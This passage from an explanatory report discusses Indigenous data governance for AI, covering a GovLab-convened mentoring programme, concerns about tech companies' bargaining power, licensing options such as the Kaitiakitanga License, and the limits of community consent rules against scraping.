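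The proposal is modest so far. The GovLab (2026) announced the New York meeting as a 90-minute working lunch. The programme that follows offers six months of training and mentoring to five or six Indigenous-led initiatives and ends with a presentation to potential funders. It does not bind any company. AIthropology Lab notes that a technology company is among the conveners, while communities have less money and bargaining power. Microsoft has also signed the coalition's plan for open data, so it supports both approaches.

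Verhulst and colleagues warn that a single model of governance for every community would become another form of pressure from above. Members of a community may also disagree about who can grant permission, especially where several dialects or families share a story. More than one kind of agreement is already available. Mozilla Data Collective, another signatory, lets communities share data sets on their own terms. The Kaitiakitanga License, named after the Māori concept of guardianship, is mentioned in the notes to *Big Tech Colon-AI-lism* (2026), an episode of the podcast Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 with Te Hiku's Keoni Mahelona.

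All such agreements depend on developers asking first. A commons can refuse a company's request for data or set conditions on how the data is used, but its rules alone can't stop a company from copying the same recordings from a public website.
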